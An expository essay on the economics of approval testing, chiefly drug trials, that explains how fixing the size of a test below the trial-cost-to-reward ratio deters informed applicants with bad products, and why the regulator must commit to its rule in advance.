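# Fixed error rates in approval testing as a deterrent to informed applicants

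## A regulator, an applicant who knows more, and a costly test

In approval testing, a regulator lets a product onto the market only if its test results meet a standard set beforehand. Chance affects the results, so some useless products pass and some useful ones fail. Drug approval is the standard example. A pharmaceutical company pays for a clinical trial, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides from the data whether the company may sell the drug. International guidelines prescribe a statistical test that keeps the chance of approving an ineffective drug below a fixed level, usually 1%, 5% or 10%.

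For decades, critics in many fields have attacked these levels as arbitrary. Since about 2014, a small literature in economics and statistics has offered a new defence of fixing a level, though not of the customary numbers. The company usually knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and it spends its own money on the trial. If a bad drug's chance of approval is low enough, the company that owns it can expect to lose money by running the trial. The same defence may also apply to the tests an AI system must pass before release, depending on how closely that setting resembles the one the theory describes.

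### One firm's decision

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that can pay $10 million for a clinical trial. The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator does not. The trial leads to approval 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it does not. If the market is worth $100 million, a company with a worthless drug would earn an average of $5 million from the trial, less than the trial costs. If the market is worth $1 billion, it would earn an average of $50 million, so running the trial would be profitable on average.

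Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, wrote this situation down as a game with a fixed order of moves:

1. The regulator announces an approval rule, which states for every possible test result whether the product will pass.
2. The applicant, knowing the product's quality, decides whether to pay for the test.
3. If the applicant pays, the data arrive. The money is gone whatever they show.
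4. The regulator approves or rejects, as the rule dictates.

If the applicant doesn't apply, both sides get nothing. If the applicant pays for the test and the product fails, the applicant loses the cost of the test, C, and the regulator is no worse off. If the product passes, the applicant earns the reward R minus C, and the regulator gets whatever the product is worth to the public, which may be negative. Both sides know C, R and how well the test separates good products from bad ones, but only the applicant knows the product's quality. The announcement in the first step must bind the regulator.

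Later work has kept this order. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, use it for studies that test several treatments at once, and Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend it to trials in which evidence accumulates and the applicant may stop early. Much of this literature calls the regulator the "principal" and the applicant the "agent", and treats drugs as one case among several. A journal judging a paper, or a technology company judging an engineer's proposed feature, is in a similar position to the regulator. The basic model assumes that the applicant knows the product's quality exactly and cannot tamper with the data. Tetenov relaxes the first assumption later in the same paper but keeps the second.

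### What an error rate measures

A bad product is one the regulator would reject if it knew the product's quality, because approving it would leave the public worse off than the status quo. A good product would leave the public better off. Statisticians usually count a drug with no benefit as bad too, and call the set of bad products the null hypothesis. Approving a bad product is a false approval, or Type I error, and rejecting a good one is a false rejection, or Type II error.

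The size of a test, written α, is the highest probability with which any bad product passes. Its power, written β, is the probability that a given good product passes, and is higher for a drug with a large benefit than for one with a slight benefit.

Regulators commonly summarize the data with a p-value. This is a number between 0 and 1, defined so that when the product is bad, the probability of a p-value at or below any level t is at most t. A rule that approves whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less therefore has a size of at most 5%. If the trial yields an estimate of the drug's benefit with normally distributed error, the rule approves when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero (the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate). It approves a drug with no benefit 5% of the time, and a drug whose true benefit is about 2.5 standard errors 80%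 of the time. Enrolling more patients shrinks the standard error, which raises the power without changing the size.

None of this gives the probability that an approved drug is bad. For that the regulator needs a prior probability, meaning a judgement made before the data arrive about how common bad products are among those submitted. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior probability. Counts make the difference easier to see. Bates and colleagues suppose that 20 ineffective drugs enter trials for every effective one, which gives, for 2,100 applications:

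| | Bad products | Good products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 2,000 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Approved | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Rejected | 1,900 | 20 | 1,920 |

The size comes from the first column alone: 100 approvals out of 2,000 bad products, or 5%. The share of approvals that are bad comes from the middle row: 100 out of 180, or 56%. Before the trials, a randomly chosen product had a 95% chance of being bad, and approval has brought that down to 56%, which is real information and still a poor record for a regulator. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, call this second quantity the Bayes false discovery rate. If π is the prior probability that a submitted product is bad, it equals

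απ / (απ + β(1 − π)).

With 100 bad products and 100 good ones, the same test would approve 5 and 80. Its size would still be 5%, but about 6% of approvals would be bad. A regulator can thus fix the size of a test without knowing anything about the pool of applicants, but needs some knowledge of the pool to work out the share of bad approvals. The pool also depends on the stakes. The 2,000 bad drugs are in the table because a $1 billion market made them worth submitting. With $100 million at stake, their owners would not apply, and every drug approved under the same test would work.

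### Why cap one error first?

Standard practice is to cap the probability of a false approval, then make false rejections as rare as that cap allows. Viviano (2024), in *Tutorial*, a set of lecture slides on the economics of hypothesis testing, takes this practice from a leading textbook and calls the preferences behind it lexicographic because, as in dictionary order, the second criterion matters only once the first is settled. A regulator who followed them literally would refuse to let the size rise from 5% to 5.1% even if the power for some valuable class of drugs would jump from 50% to 90%. Jerzy Neyman, who helped found the theory of testing, was less strict. In 1935 he and a co-author wrote that a 1% level had proved too stringent in several practical cases, and that fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other.

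The custom is hard to justify with ordinary decision theory, which began with Abraham Wald's 1950 book. That theory treats a statistical decision as a game against nature, in which nature fixes the product's quality and the statistician decides after seeing the data. To compare rules, the statistician assigns a loss to each kind of mistake and calculates each rule's average loss for every possible quality. Usually no rule is best for all of them. The Bayesian approach chooses a rule by averaging over a prior, while the minimax approach picks the rule whose worst case is least bad. Both approaches trade one error off against the other.

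The trade-off can still produce a 5% test if false approvals are treated as much worse than false rejections. Suppose the loss is K points for a false approval and 1 point for a false rejection. The worst average loss from a bad product is then Kα. A barely good product passes about as often as the worst bad one, so the worst average loss from a good product is 1 − α. Lowering α reduces the first loss and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at α = 1/(K + 1). As Tetenov points out, a 5% test then requires a K of 19, and a 1% test requires 99. These weights seem large for many decisions. A uniform 5% level also implies that false approvals are 19 times as bad as false rejections for every drug and every disease, which would be odd.

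Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, arrive at a much smaller number. Researchers planning a trial normally choose the smallest benefit worth detecting and recruit enough patients to give a drug with that benefit an 80% chance of passing. If rejecting a drug counts as an error only when its benefit is at least that large, the highest probability of a false rejection is 20%. A false approval then needs only 4 times the weight of a false rejection, since 4 × 5% = 20%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that testing has a proper basis in Wald's theory, but take no strong position on whether that basis is satisfactory.

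The smaller weight requires treating the rejection of a drug with a real but lesser benefit as no loss. The weight of 4 also fits a 5% level only at the sample size that yields 80% power. With twice as many patients, the same weight would imply a level of just under 2%, whereas convention would keep it at 5%.

Tetenov stresses a further weakness of counting errors, which is that approving a drug slightly worse than the existing treatment is assigned the same loss as approving one that is gravely worse. Much of the more recent work makes the loss proportional to the size of the mistake, a measure that economists call regret. If harm done and benefit forgone weigh equally, the minimax rule is to approve whatever did better in the trial, however small the margin, which is a test with a size of 50%. Herbert Simon had argued for the same policy in 1945, for cases where someone has to choose between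 two options at a given time. *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (Manski 2019) concludes more generally that decision theory should replace hypothesis testing when the purpose is to choose a treatment.

Putting extra weight on harm makes the test stricter, but only slowly. Tetenov calculated the effect in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (2012). Weighting harm three times as heavily as forgone benefit, which might be considered ordinary loss aversion, gives a test with a size of 34%. A 5% test requires weighting harm 102 times as heavily, and a 1% test requires 970 times.

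The factor is so large because the bad products most likely to pass are the ones that do least harm. Under a 5% rule with normally distributed errors, the bad drug with the worst average loss has an effect about 0.4 standard errors below zero. It passes 2% of the time, for an average loss of roughly 0.008 standard errors. The good drug with the worst average loss has a benefit of about 1.45 standard errors and fails 58% of the time, for an average loss of roughly 0.84. The two losses are equal only if harm weighs about 102 times as much as forgone benefit. A regulator who weighted harm that heavily would reject a drug with a 98% chance of helping patients and a 2% chance of harming them to the same degree. Few people would defend that as a general policy. Viviano and colleagues cite the same two factors and call the asymmetry extreme.

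### From nature to a self-interested applicant

A regulator could avoid weights by judging each rule only by its worst outcome for the public, compared with leaving things as they are, but the best rule would then be to reject every drug regardless of the evidence. Rejection always scores zero, even when the drug is good, because nothing changes. Approving a bad drug scores below zero. Since the data are noisy, any rule that sometimes approves will sometimes approve a bad drug, so its worst-case average is negative. Charles Manski took this result in 2004 as a reason to doubt that the worst-case criterion is useful for such decisions.

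Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, keeps the criterion but replaces nature, which assigns qualities without regard to the approval rule, with an applicant who reads the rule before deciding whether the test is worth paying for. If the size is below the ratio of the test's cost to the reward from approval, the owner of a bad product expects to lose money and does not apply, so the product never harms the public. The regulator's worst case is then zero, as good as under blanket rejection, and products that pass the test can still reach the market. The cap on false approvals comes first in this game because it determines who applies, and its level follows from costs and rewards that the regulator can try to estimate. Tetenov goes as far as to say that the purpose of such a test is to give applicants a reason to act on what they already know, not to learn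 a product's quality from the data.

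## How a cap on false approvals keeps bad products from being submitted

### The deterrence condition

An applicant whose product passes the test with probability p earns pR on average and pays C whatever happens, so the expected profit from applying is pR − C. Applying makes sense only if p is above C/R, the cost-to-reward ratio. A bad product passes with a probability of at most α, the size of the test, so its owner can expect at best αR − C. If

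α < C/R,

every owner of a bad product expects to lose money and stays out. This inequality is the deterrence condition.

The argument concerns honest applicants, which *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) describes as companies that compare cost, revenue and the likely result of a trial. Falsifying data carries heavy legal and reputational risks, but companies are free to decide whether to run a trial, and a well-chosen threshold influences that decision.

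Bates and colleagues describe a $10 million trial in which an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, the trial costs 10% of that reward, which is more than the 5% chance of winning it, so owners of ineffective drugs are deterred from applying. The owner of an effective drug still gains $70 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion, the trial costs only 1% of the reward, and the owner of an ineffective drug gains $40 million on average.

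A size of 0.5% restores deterrence, because an ineffective drug then earns an average of $5 million from a trial that costs $10 million. If the owners of 2,000 ineffective drugs applied anyway, the stricter test would approve 10 of them, down from 100 under the old test. But the owners expect to lose money, so they don't apply, and no ineffective drugs are approved. The fall from 100 to 10 comes from the stricter test alone, while the fall from 10 to zero depends on what the owners know about their drugs and the rule.

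Tetenov points out that retrying after a failure does not help the owner of a bad product. If the test's size is 5%, an ineffective drug needs 20 trials on average to win approval. Those trials would cost $200 million, while approval is worth only $100 million. Each new trial is a bet with the same expected loss, so no plan for when to stop can make a series of them profitable on average. But the owner of an effective drug that failed through bad luck has good reason to pay for a second trial. This reasoning assumes that every attempt costs the full amount, so it fails if a company can reanalyse the same data until something passes.

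The condition also concerns averages, and companies differ in how they treat risk. Chugg and colleagues call an arrangement "null-deterring" if no owner of a bad product can make an expected profit from it under any strategy, and the regulator can check this without knowing the applicant's attitude to risk. But a cautious company would stay away even if α were slightly above C/R, and a company close to bankruptcy might apply even with α below C/R, since its creditors would bear most of the loss.

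### Why no rule has a better worst case

Tetenov proves the result for products of any quality, not just for two types. Let θ be the quality of a product, v(θ) the public's gain or loss if the regulator approves it, R(θ) the owner's reward from approval, and A(θ) the probability that the product passes the test. A product is bad if v(θ) is negative. The owner applies if A(θ)R(θ) is at least C. The regulator's average payoff is v(θ)A(θ) if the owner applies and zero otherwise.

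Take any approval rule under which A(θ) is below C/R(θ) for every bad product. The proof has three steps:

1. No rule can give the regulator more than zero when the product is bad, because approval does harm and anything else leaves matters as they were. The worst case of any rule is therefore zero or lower.
2. Under the rule in question, the owner of a bad product does not apply, so the regulator's payoff from every bad product is exactly zero.
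3. A good product gives the regulator zero if its owner stays out and zero or more if its owner applies.

The worst case of this rule is therefore zero, which is the highest possible. Economists call a rule with the highest possible worst-case payoff a maximin rule. (Papers that count losses instead of payoffs call it minimax.)

The proof requires no assumptions about the data or how the rule uses them, so it also covers some very poor rules. Rejecting everything is a maximin rule, and so is ignoring the data and approving one applicant in 200 by lottery. In the $1 billion market, no one would pay $10 million for a 0.5% chance of approval, so the owners of good drugs would stay out along with the owners of bad ones. To choose among the maximin rules, the regulator has to consider how each affects good products.

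### Separating good products from bad at zero benefit

For this step Tetenov assumes that quality is a single number, the product's benefit compared with the status quo, so that bad products are those with θ below zero. The data must also have what statisticians call the monotone likelihood ratio property. Write f(x; θ) for the probability density of test result x when quality is θ. For any two results x₁ > x₂ and any two qualities θ₁ > θ₂, the property requires that

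f(x₁; θ₁) / f(x₂; θ₁) ≥ f(x₁; θ₂) / f(x₂; θ₂).

For any two test results, the higher one becomes more likely relative to the lower one as the product gets better. Estimates with normally distributed errors have this property. A test would lack it if an extremely high score were more typical of a faulty instrument than of an excellent product.

Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin showed in 1956 that this property lets a regulator replace any approval rule with a threshold rule that approves good products at least as often and bad products no more often, so the regulator needs to consider only threshold rules. The property also ensures that under a threshold rule, the chance of passing rises with quality.

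The regulator can now set the threshold so that a product with zero benefit passes with probability C/R. Products with a positive benefit pass more often than that, so their owners apply, while owners of products with a negative benefit do not apply because their products pass less often. The regulator therefore receives applications only for products it would want to approve, even though it cannot observe any product's quality. Tetenov calls a test with this threshold fully deterrent.

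If the trial produces an estimate of the benefit with normally distributed error and a standard error of σ, the test approves when the estimate is above

σΦ⁻¹(1 − C/R).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. Tetenov's 2014 draft omits the "1 −" from the formula. This must be a mistake, because with a cost-to-reward ratio of 10%, the printed formula would put the threshold 1.28 standard errors below zero, and 90% of drugs with no benefit would pass. Viviano and colleagues give the correct formula.

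The owner of a product with exactly zero benefit breaks even on average, and in the model approving the product does no harm. A regulator who considers useless drugs harmful, perhaps because patients pay for them, has to subtract that harm when measuring benefit or choose a test size slightly below C/R.

Tetenov also assumes that better products earn at least as much as worse ones, so the regulator needs to know only what a product with zero benefit would earn. This assumption could fail if, for example, a manufacturer saved money by leaving out a safety feature. The regulator would then have to check the condition for each level of harm, although there is some room for error because worse products pass less often. In a test with a size of 1%, a product whose true effect is half a standard error below zero passes only about 0.24% of the time. If the cost-to-reward ratio at zero benefit is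 also 1%, the owner of the worse product would apply only if it earned more than four times as much as a product with zero benefit.

The reward for getting a bad drug approved is probably smaller than in the model of Bates and colleagues, which leaves out legal liability, damage to reputation and the role of insurers. A company that sells a bad drug may face lawsuits, or find that insurers refuse to pay for it. A somewhat larger test size would therefore still deter the company from submitting the drug.

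### What a stricter test costs

If the estimates of C and R are right, setting the size below C/R deters no additional bad products, because their owners are already staying out, and it reduces the approval of good ones. The stricter test is therefore inadmissible, which means that another rule does at least as well for every quality and better for some. A size above C/R makes some bad products profitable to submit, so the test's worst case falls below zero. Tetenov concludes that the test of size C/R is the only rule that is both maximin and admissible.

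In the $100 million market, the cost-to-reward ratio is 10%, so the fully deterrent threshold is 1.28 standard errors. If the regulator instead uses the customary 5% test, with a threshold of 1.645, good products are approved less often. A drug with a true benefit of one standard error would pass 26% of the time instead of 39%. Companies would not submit drugs with a benefit of less than about 0.36 standard errors, because the chance of approval would be under 10% and a trial would lose money on average.

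In the $1 billion market, effective drugs are worth submitting under almost any test, so a stricter test keeps them off the market only by making more of their trials fail. The effective drug in the example passes a 5% test 80% of the time. With the same number of patients, it would pass a 1% test 56% of the time and a 0.5% test 46% of the time. Any false approval rate below 1% deters the owners of ineffective drugs. Compared with a test just below 1%, a 0.5% test would therefore reject about 10 more of every 100 effective drugs without adding any deterrence. A company could restore the 80% chance of passing under the 0.5% test, but it would need nearly 90% more patients than under the 5% test.

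Viviano and colleagues derive the same level from a broader goal. Their regulator wants the best possible worst case and also wants to encourage research on good products. A good product's chance of passing must be at least C/R for its owner to break even, and a bad product's chance must be at most C/R to deter its owner from submitting it. With a single product and normally distributed errors, a threshold test meets both requirements only if its size is exactly C/R. This result holds however strongly the regulator values research, which is useful because legislators seldom state the relative importance of an agency's aims.

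Uncertainty about C and R is a better reason for strictness. Viviano and colleagues show that the regulator does not need to know the exact cost, because a rule that deters applicants at the lowest plausible cost also deters them at any higher one. Likewise, a rule that deters them at the highest plausible reward also deters them at any lower one. Suppose the regulator knows only that a trial costs between $10 million and $20 million and that approval is worth between $200 million and $1 billion. C/R could then be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and a size just under 1% deters applicants with bad drugs across that whole range. But if the true ratio is 10%, owners of drugs with benefits of up to about one standard error will not apply either. Better estimates of costs and rewards would let more good drugs through without weakening deterrence.

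### A level for each product

Trial costs and markets vary widely from product to product, so the level that just deters bad applicants does too. Bates and colleagues observe that a uniform 5% test is too loose when C/R is below 5% and needlessly strict when it is above. For a trial that costs $10 million and has normally distributed errors, the effects are as follows, with benefits and thresholds in standard errors:

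| Reward from approval | C/R | Fully deterrent threshold | Products submitted under a uniform 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 1.28 | Only those with a benefit above 0.36 |
| $200 million | 5% | 1.64 | All good products and no bad ones |
| $1 billion | 1% | 2.33 | All good products, and bad ones down to 0.68 below zero |

The bottom row also shows that deterrence weakens gradually. Even with $1 billion at stake, the 5% test deters the worst products, because their chance of passing is below 1%. The only harmful products it fails to deter are those with small negative effects. But these effects are small only relative to the trial's standard error, which is large when there are few patients. In such a trial, a drug 0.68 standard errors below zero could do serious harm.

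Larger trials cost more, so the test can be looser. Viviano and colleagues calculate that if 2.5% is the right level for a standard trial of one drug, 3.2% is right for a trial with twice as many patients. Weighing errors in the ordinary way instead gives a stricter level for a larger trial, because the regulator can use the information from additional patients to reduce both kinds of error. In the incentive argument, additional patients are also an expense, and a company that has committed more money to a trial needs less discouragement.

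The resulting levels can be far from the customary ones. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts the level at about 15% for an average trial that companies run just before seeking approval.

A regulator tied to a conventional level can still change C/R. Tetenov gives the example of the Orphan Drug Act, a US law that reduces C/R for rare-disease drugs by effectively lowering the cost of testing and raising the reward for approval. Where a 5% test had been too strict for the size of the market, a subsidy can bring the ratio down towards 5%, so that more good drugs are worth testing. If the ratio falls below 5%, some bad drugs become worth testing too.

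If a regulator set a separate level for each product, a company would gain from exaggerating the cost of its trial or understating its market, because either would earn it an easier test. A uniform level avoids this problem. Costs are easier to check than future sales. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require companies to declare costs when registering a trial, and note that contracts with hospitals and research firms often contain the figures. Sales are harder to check because they are forecasts, and the company usually knows more about them than the regulator does.

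### How large is the supply of bad products?

The deterrence condition works equally well against one bad product or a million, but the number of bad products affects whether the regulator should insist on complete deterrence. A slightly looser test would attract some mildly bad products but also approve more of the good ones, which is worthwhile if bad products are rare. Tetenov proves that a regulator who has a prior for the pool of potential products, and expects some of them to be good, will always choose a somewhat lower threshold than the fully deterrent one. As the share of bad products in the pool approaches 100%, the best threshold rises towards the fully deterrent one. The case for a size of exactly C/R therefore depends on bad products far outnumbering good ones.

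In the $1 billion market, the share of approvals that go to ineffective drugs under the 5% test rises from 56% when there are 20 ineffective drugs for each effective one to 93% when there are 200 and 99% when there are 2,000. With a test size below 1%, that share is zero in all three cases.

Tetenov argues that the supply of bad ideas is nearly unlimited, mainly because they are easy to produce. Anyone could list thousands of school reforms meant to raise test scores while knowing that they have no merit. He also cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who called useful combinations of ideas "an infinitely small minority". In a later lecture, Tetenov adds that improvements may get harder to find as the best ones come into use. Bates and colleagues point to the seemingly endless stock of drug candidates that companies have abandoned. According to 2013 figures from the American drug industry,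 only one of every 5,000 to 10,000 compounds that entered development won approval.

Abandoned drugs support the premise better than school reforms do. A regulator can't test an idea until someone turns it into a product, which may take years and a great deal of money. Whatever the applicant has yet to spend is part of C and makes deterrence easier. A company with an abandoned drug has already spent much of that money and cannot recover it. If the drug is ready for a final trial, the company can get a chance of approval for little more than the cost of that trial. The premise is weaker in fields where a product is expensive to build, few organizations can build one, and there is no existing stock of failed products.

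Even in the drug industry, the supply of bad products is limited. Testing 2,000 ineffective drugs at $10 million each would cost $20 billion and require a huge number of patients. If several ineffective drugs for the same disease won approval, they would also share its market, which would reduce the reward for the next one. Entry would stop once αR fell to C. The harm could still be serious, because 20 bad drugs for every good one are enough to make most approvals bad.

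A regulator who receives few bad applications cannot tell whether bad products are rare or the test is keeping them away. Tetenov notes that every field that tests hypotheses already has some deterrent in place, and the people it deters leave no record. Suppose that every drug submitted in the $100 million market turns out to work. The 5% test is stricter than it needs to be, since any size below 10% deters just as well, but the regulator could not conclude that bad drugs are scarce and that a 20% test would also be safe. In the example with only two kinds of drug, an ineffective drug would bring in an average of $20 million from a $10 million trial under a 20% test, so all the ineffective drugs that had been held back would become worth submitting.

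The number of failed trials does not show how many products companies know to be bad but would submit if the odds of approval improved. In the model with perfectly informed applicants, nobody ever tests a bad product. Viviano and colleagues concede that this may seem unrealistic and attribute it to the assumption that applicants know their product's quality exactly. In practice, most drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval, and many of the companies behind them presumably hoped that their drug would work. Their failures show how often hopeful companies are wrong, but do not include the drugs that companies held back because they knew they were bad.

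Products that nobody submits leave no records, but a regulator could learn something about them by loosening the test in small steps. When quality varies continuously, the first additional applicants would be those whose products are only just bad, so the experiment would do little harm at first, but it would also reveal little about how many much worse products a larger change would bring in. A regulator who sets the size from C/R can avoid the experiment, because trial costs and drug sales are recorded.

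## Posterior probabilities and the need to commit to a rule in advance

A Bayesian statistician might ask why the regulator should fix the size of a test at all. The regulator could instead calculate the probability that each product is good and approve it if that probability is high enough. If the harm from approving a bad product equals the benefit from approving a good one, the regulator would approve any product that is more likely to be good than bad.

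The prior describes the products that applicants submit, so it depends on the approval rule, which applicants look at before deciding what to submit. A naive regulator takes its prior from past applicants and assumes the pool will stay the same under any rule. A case-by-case regulator foresees who will apply but doesn't commit to a rule, and judges each product after seeing the data. A committed regulator also foresees who will apply, but binds itself to a rule beforehand. All three can apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still get very different results.

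The $10 million trial from Bates and colleagues shows the differences. It has 5% size and 80% power, and there are 20 potential ineffective drugs for every effective one. In the calculations below, approving an effective drug counts as a gain of 1 and approving an ineffective one as a loss of 1.

### A prior that ignores the rule

Suppose that m bad products apply for every good one. A trial result then makes a product more likely good than bad if good products produce that result more than m times as often as bad ones. With normally distributed errors, an effective drug needs a true benefit of 2.49 standard errors to pass 80% of the time. Bayes' theorem then tells the regulator to approve when the estimated benefit, in standard errors, is above

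1.24 + ln(m)/2.49.

If m is 20, the threshold is 2.45 standard errors, and an ineffective drug passes 0.7% of the time. With a $10 million trial and a $1 billion market, the cost-to-reward ratio is 1%. Because the pass rate is lower than this, the owners of ineffective drugs don't apply, and every approved drug works. After some years, the naive regulator concludes that bad drugs are rare. If it then assumes that one applicant in 100 has an ineffective drug, the formula gives a threshold of 0.6 standard errors below zero. An ineffective drug passes that test 73% of the time, so its owner can spend $10 million on a trial and receive about $730 million on average.

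All 20 owners of ineffective drugs now apply, and the regulator approves 14 or 15 ineffective drugs for each effective one. When the damage shows up in the record, the regulator goes back to a prior of 20 to 1 and tightens the test. The owners of ineffective drugs then stop applying, and the cycle can begin again.

The share of bad applicants depends partly on the regulator's own rule, but a naive regulator treats it as a fact about drugs. Tetenov compares this regulator's goal, which is to maximize the average of v(θ)A(θ) over all potential products, with the correct one, in which any product whose owner would not apply counts as zero.

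A regulator could stop the cycle by keeping its prior fixed regardless of its record, but its rule would still be unreliable. A fixed prior of 20 to 1 gives a test with a size of 0.7% in every market. In a $2 billion market, an ineffective drug would bring in an average of $14 million from a trial that costs $10 million. The formula leaves out the cost of the trial and the reward from approval, which together determine who applies.

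### Deciding case by case

Suppose the regulator understands applicants perfectly but decides on each product after seeing the data. If it deterred every owner of a bad product, only owners of good products would apply. The posterior probability that a product is good would then be 100% whatever the trial showed, and rejecting a product over a poor result would only deprive patients of something that works. The regulator would therefore approve everything. Companies can foresee this, so the owners of bad products would apply after all.

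Bad products also cannot all apply. In the $1 billion market, suppose the regulator sees only whether a drug passed the 5% test. If all the ineffective drugs enter trials, 20 for each effective one, an average of 1 ineffective drug passes for every 0.8 effective ones. A drug that passes is then more likely bad than good, so the regulator rejects even drugs that pass, and no one has a reason to apply.

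The stable outcome lies between these extremes:

1. For each good product, 16 of the 20 bad ones apply. An average of 0.8 good products and 0.8 bad ones pass, so a pass leaves the odds even and the regulator does not mind whether it approves or rejects.
2. The regulator approves one in five of the products that pass. A bad product's chance of approval is then 5% × 20% = 1%, which is worth $10 million. Its owner breaks even and does not mind whether to apply.
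3. A good product's chance of approval is 80% × 20% = 16%, which is worth $160 million, so every owner of a good product applies.

Economists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, but half of the approved drugs are bad and the regulator's net gain is zero. It would do as well by banning new drugs. (That is an equilibrium too: if the regulator rejects everything, no one applies.)

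If a regulator could commit to a rule in advance, it could announce that it will approve slightly fewer than one in five of the drugs that pass, chosen by lottery. The owners of bad drugs would then stay out, and the net gain would be 0.16 per good drug. The regulator would do better to drop the lottery and raise the threshold to just above 2.33 standard errors. The test would then have a size just under 1% and power of about 56%, and the net gain would rise to 0.56 per good drug.

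Commitment accounts for only about 0.15 of the rise from 0 to 0.56. The rest comes from seeing the trial's actual score, which the regulator needs in order to move the threshold. A case-by-case regulator that saw the score would follow the Bayesian formula and raise its threshold with each additional bad applicant. Owners of bad drugs would keep applying until the threshold reached 2.33, where they break even, and that takes 14.8 bad applicants per good one. The regulator would then approve 56% of the good drugs and 1% of the bad ones, for a net gain of 0.42.

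| Reward from approval | What the regulator sees | Bad applicants per good one, without commitment | Net gain per good product, without commitment | Net gain, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Pass or fail | 16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| $1 billion | Full score | 14.8 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| $100 million | Pass or fail | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| $100 million | Full score | 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

With the full score, the two kinds of regulator use almost the same threshold. The committed regulator keeps to it because it promised to, while the case-by-case regulator does so only because so many of its applicants have bad products, and it would relax the threshold if fewer of them applied. Those applications harm the public through bad approvals and wasted research, since companies spend $148 million testing ineffective drugs for each effective one.

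In the $100 million market, the 5% test is strict enough to deter applicants with ineffective drugs, but the regulator is tempted to approve drugs that fail it. A regulator that sees only pass or fail approves about one in 19 of the drugs that fail, which is just enough for applicants with ineffective drugs to break even. One ineffective drug is then submitted for every five effective ones. Promising never to approve a failed drug would raise the net gain only from 0.79 to 0.80. Commitment is worth more when the regulator sees the full score, because the regulator can then approve near misses. Without commitment, the regulator does slightly worse with the full score than with only pass or fail.

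### What other models of approval find

More information can also hurt an uncommitted regulator in richer models. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) studies applicants who can raise their scores through effort, which is easier for better applicants. The regulator sees a noisy measure of this effort. Once the scores are in, an uncommitted regulator wants to approve as many good applicants as it can, and it ignores how its leniency affects who makes the effort. Its standard is therefore too low, and moderately bad applicants find the effort worthwhile. A more accurate test makes effort lead to approval more reliably. If the test is already accurate, further improvement draws in enough bad applicants to leave the regulator worse off.

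Committing to a rule in advance removes the problem. The regulator announces a standard high enough that no bad applicant makes the effort, and accepts that it will reject many good applicants as a result. It then gains from every improvement in accuracy.

Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a drug company that chooses when to submit. Neither the company nor the regulator knows the drug's quality for certain, but the company starts with a better estimate. It can run up to two experiments, whose results are public, before it submits or gives up. The regulator then approves the drug if its expected quality is above a minimum. A company with a high estimate needs one success to deserve approval, and a company with a low estimate needs two.

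If the regulator approved every drug with one early success, companies with low estimates would also submit theirs, so in equilibrium it rejects some drugs with one early success at random. It keeps out the worst drugs but cannot screen out those just below its minimum quality, and the average quality of the drugs it approves is often exactly that minimum. It approves some bad drugs and rejects some good ones, but would make neither mistake if it knew what the company knew and could run its own experiments.

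The model also predicts which companies' drugs will cause the errors. A large company can run trials cheaply, so when it submits early, the regulator infers that it did not need another trial and is more willing to approve the drug. After a long development, the regulator is less willing to approve a large company's drug, because the company can afford to keep testing a weak one. Among large companies, bad approvals should therefore rise with company size when development was short and fall with company size when development was long.

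Carpenter and Ting test this on FDA approvals. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they measure error by the length of later safety revisions to the drug's label. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they measure it by whether another highly developed country withdrew the drug. Among drugs with long development times, those from larger companies did have fewer errors by both measures. The evidence for drugs with short development times is weak because the only clear result comes from a group of 18 drugs. The findings suggest that companies' decisions about what to submit affect the regulator's errors, but they do not show how many of those errors a binding rule would have prevented.

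Committing to a standard in advance can make a regulator stricter or more lenient, depending on which behaviour it wants to change. In *Testing under Information Manipulation* (Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, 2021), both good and bad applicants can manipulate the evidence. If manipulation by bad applicants is the main concern and most applicants are probably bad, the best committed standard is stricter than the one a regulator would choose after the fact. If most are probably good, it is more lenient, because bad applicants are already likely to pass a low standard and lowering it further gives them less reason to manipulate the data.

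Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, also find that a regulator who commits to a rule in advance is more lenient. In their model the company has no private information, so the regulator has no informed applicants to deter. The company pays for the research and the regulator uses it for free, so the company gives up earlier than the regulator would like. A promise to accept somewhat weaker evidence keeps the company working, and both sides gain. The argument for a strict cap on false approvals therefore applies where applicants know a good deal about their products and most potential products are bad.

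### Making the promise credible

A regulator that deters bad applicants will find it hard to keep its promise to follow its approval rule. In the $1 billion market, a test with a size just under 1% rejects 44% of effective drugs. The regulator and the patients waiting for these drugs know that they work, because only the owners of effective drugs applied. Real companies are less certain about their products, so the regulator still learns something from a failed trial, but the pressure to make exceptions remains. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) examines regulators that choose what to test for over time, and warns that the commitment required by some of the best policies may be difficult to sustain.

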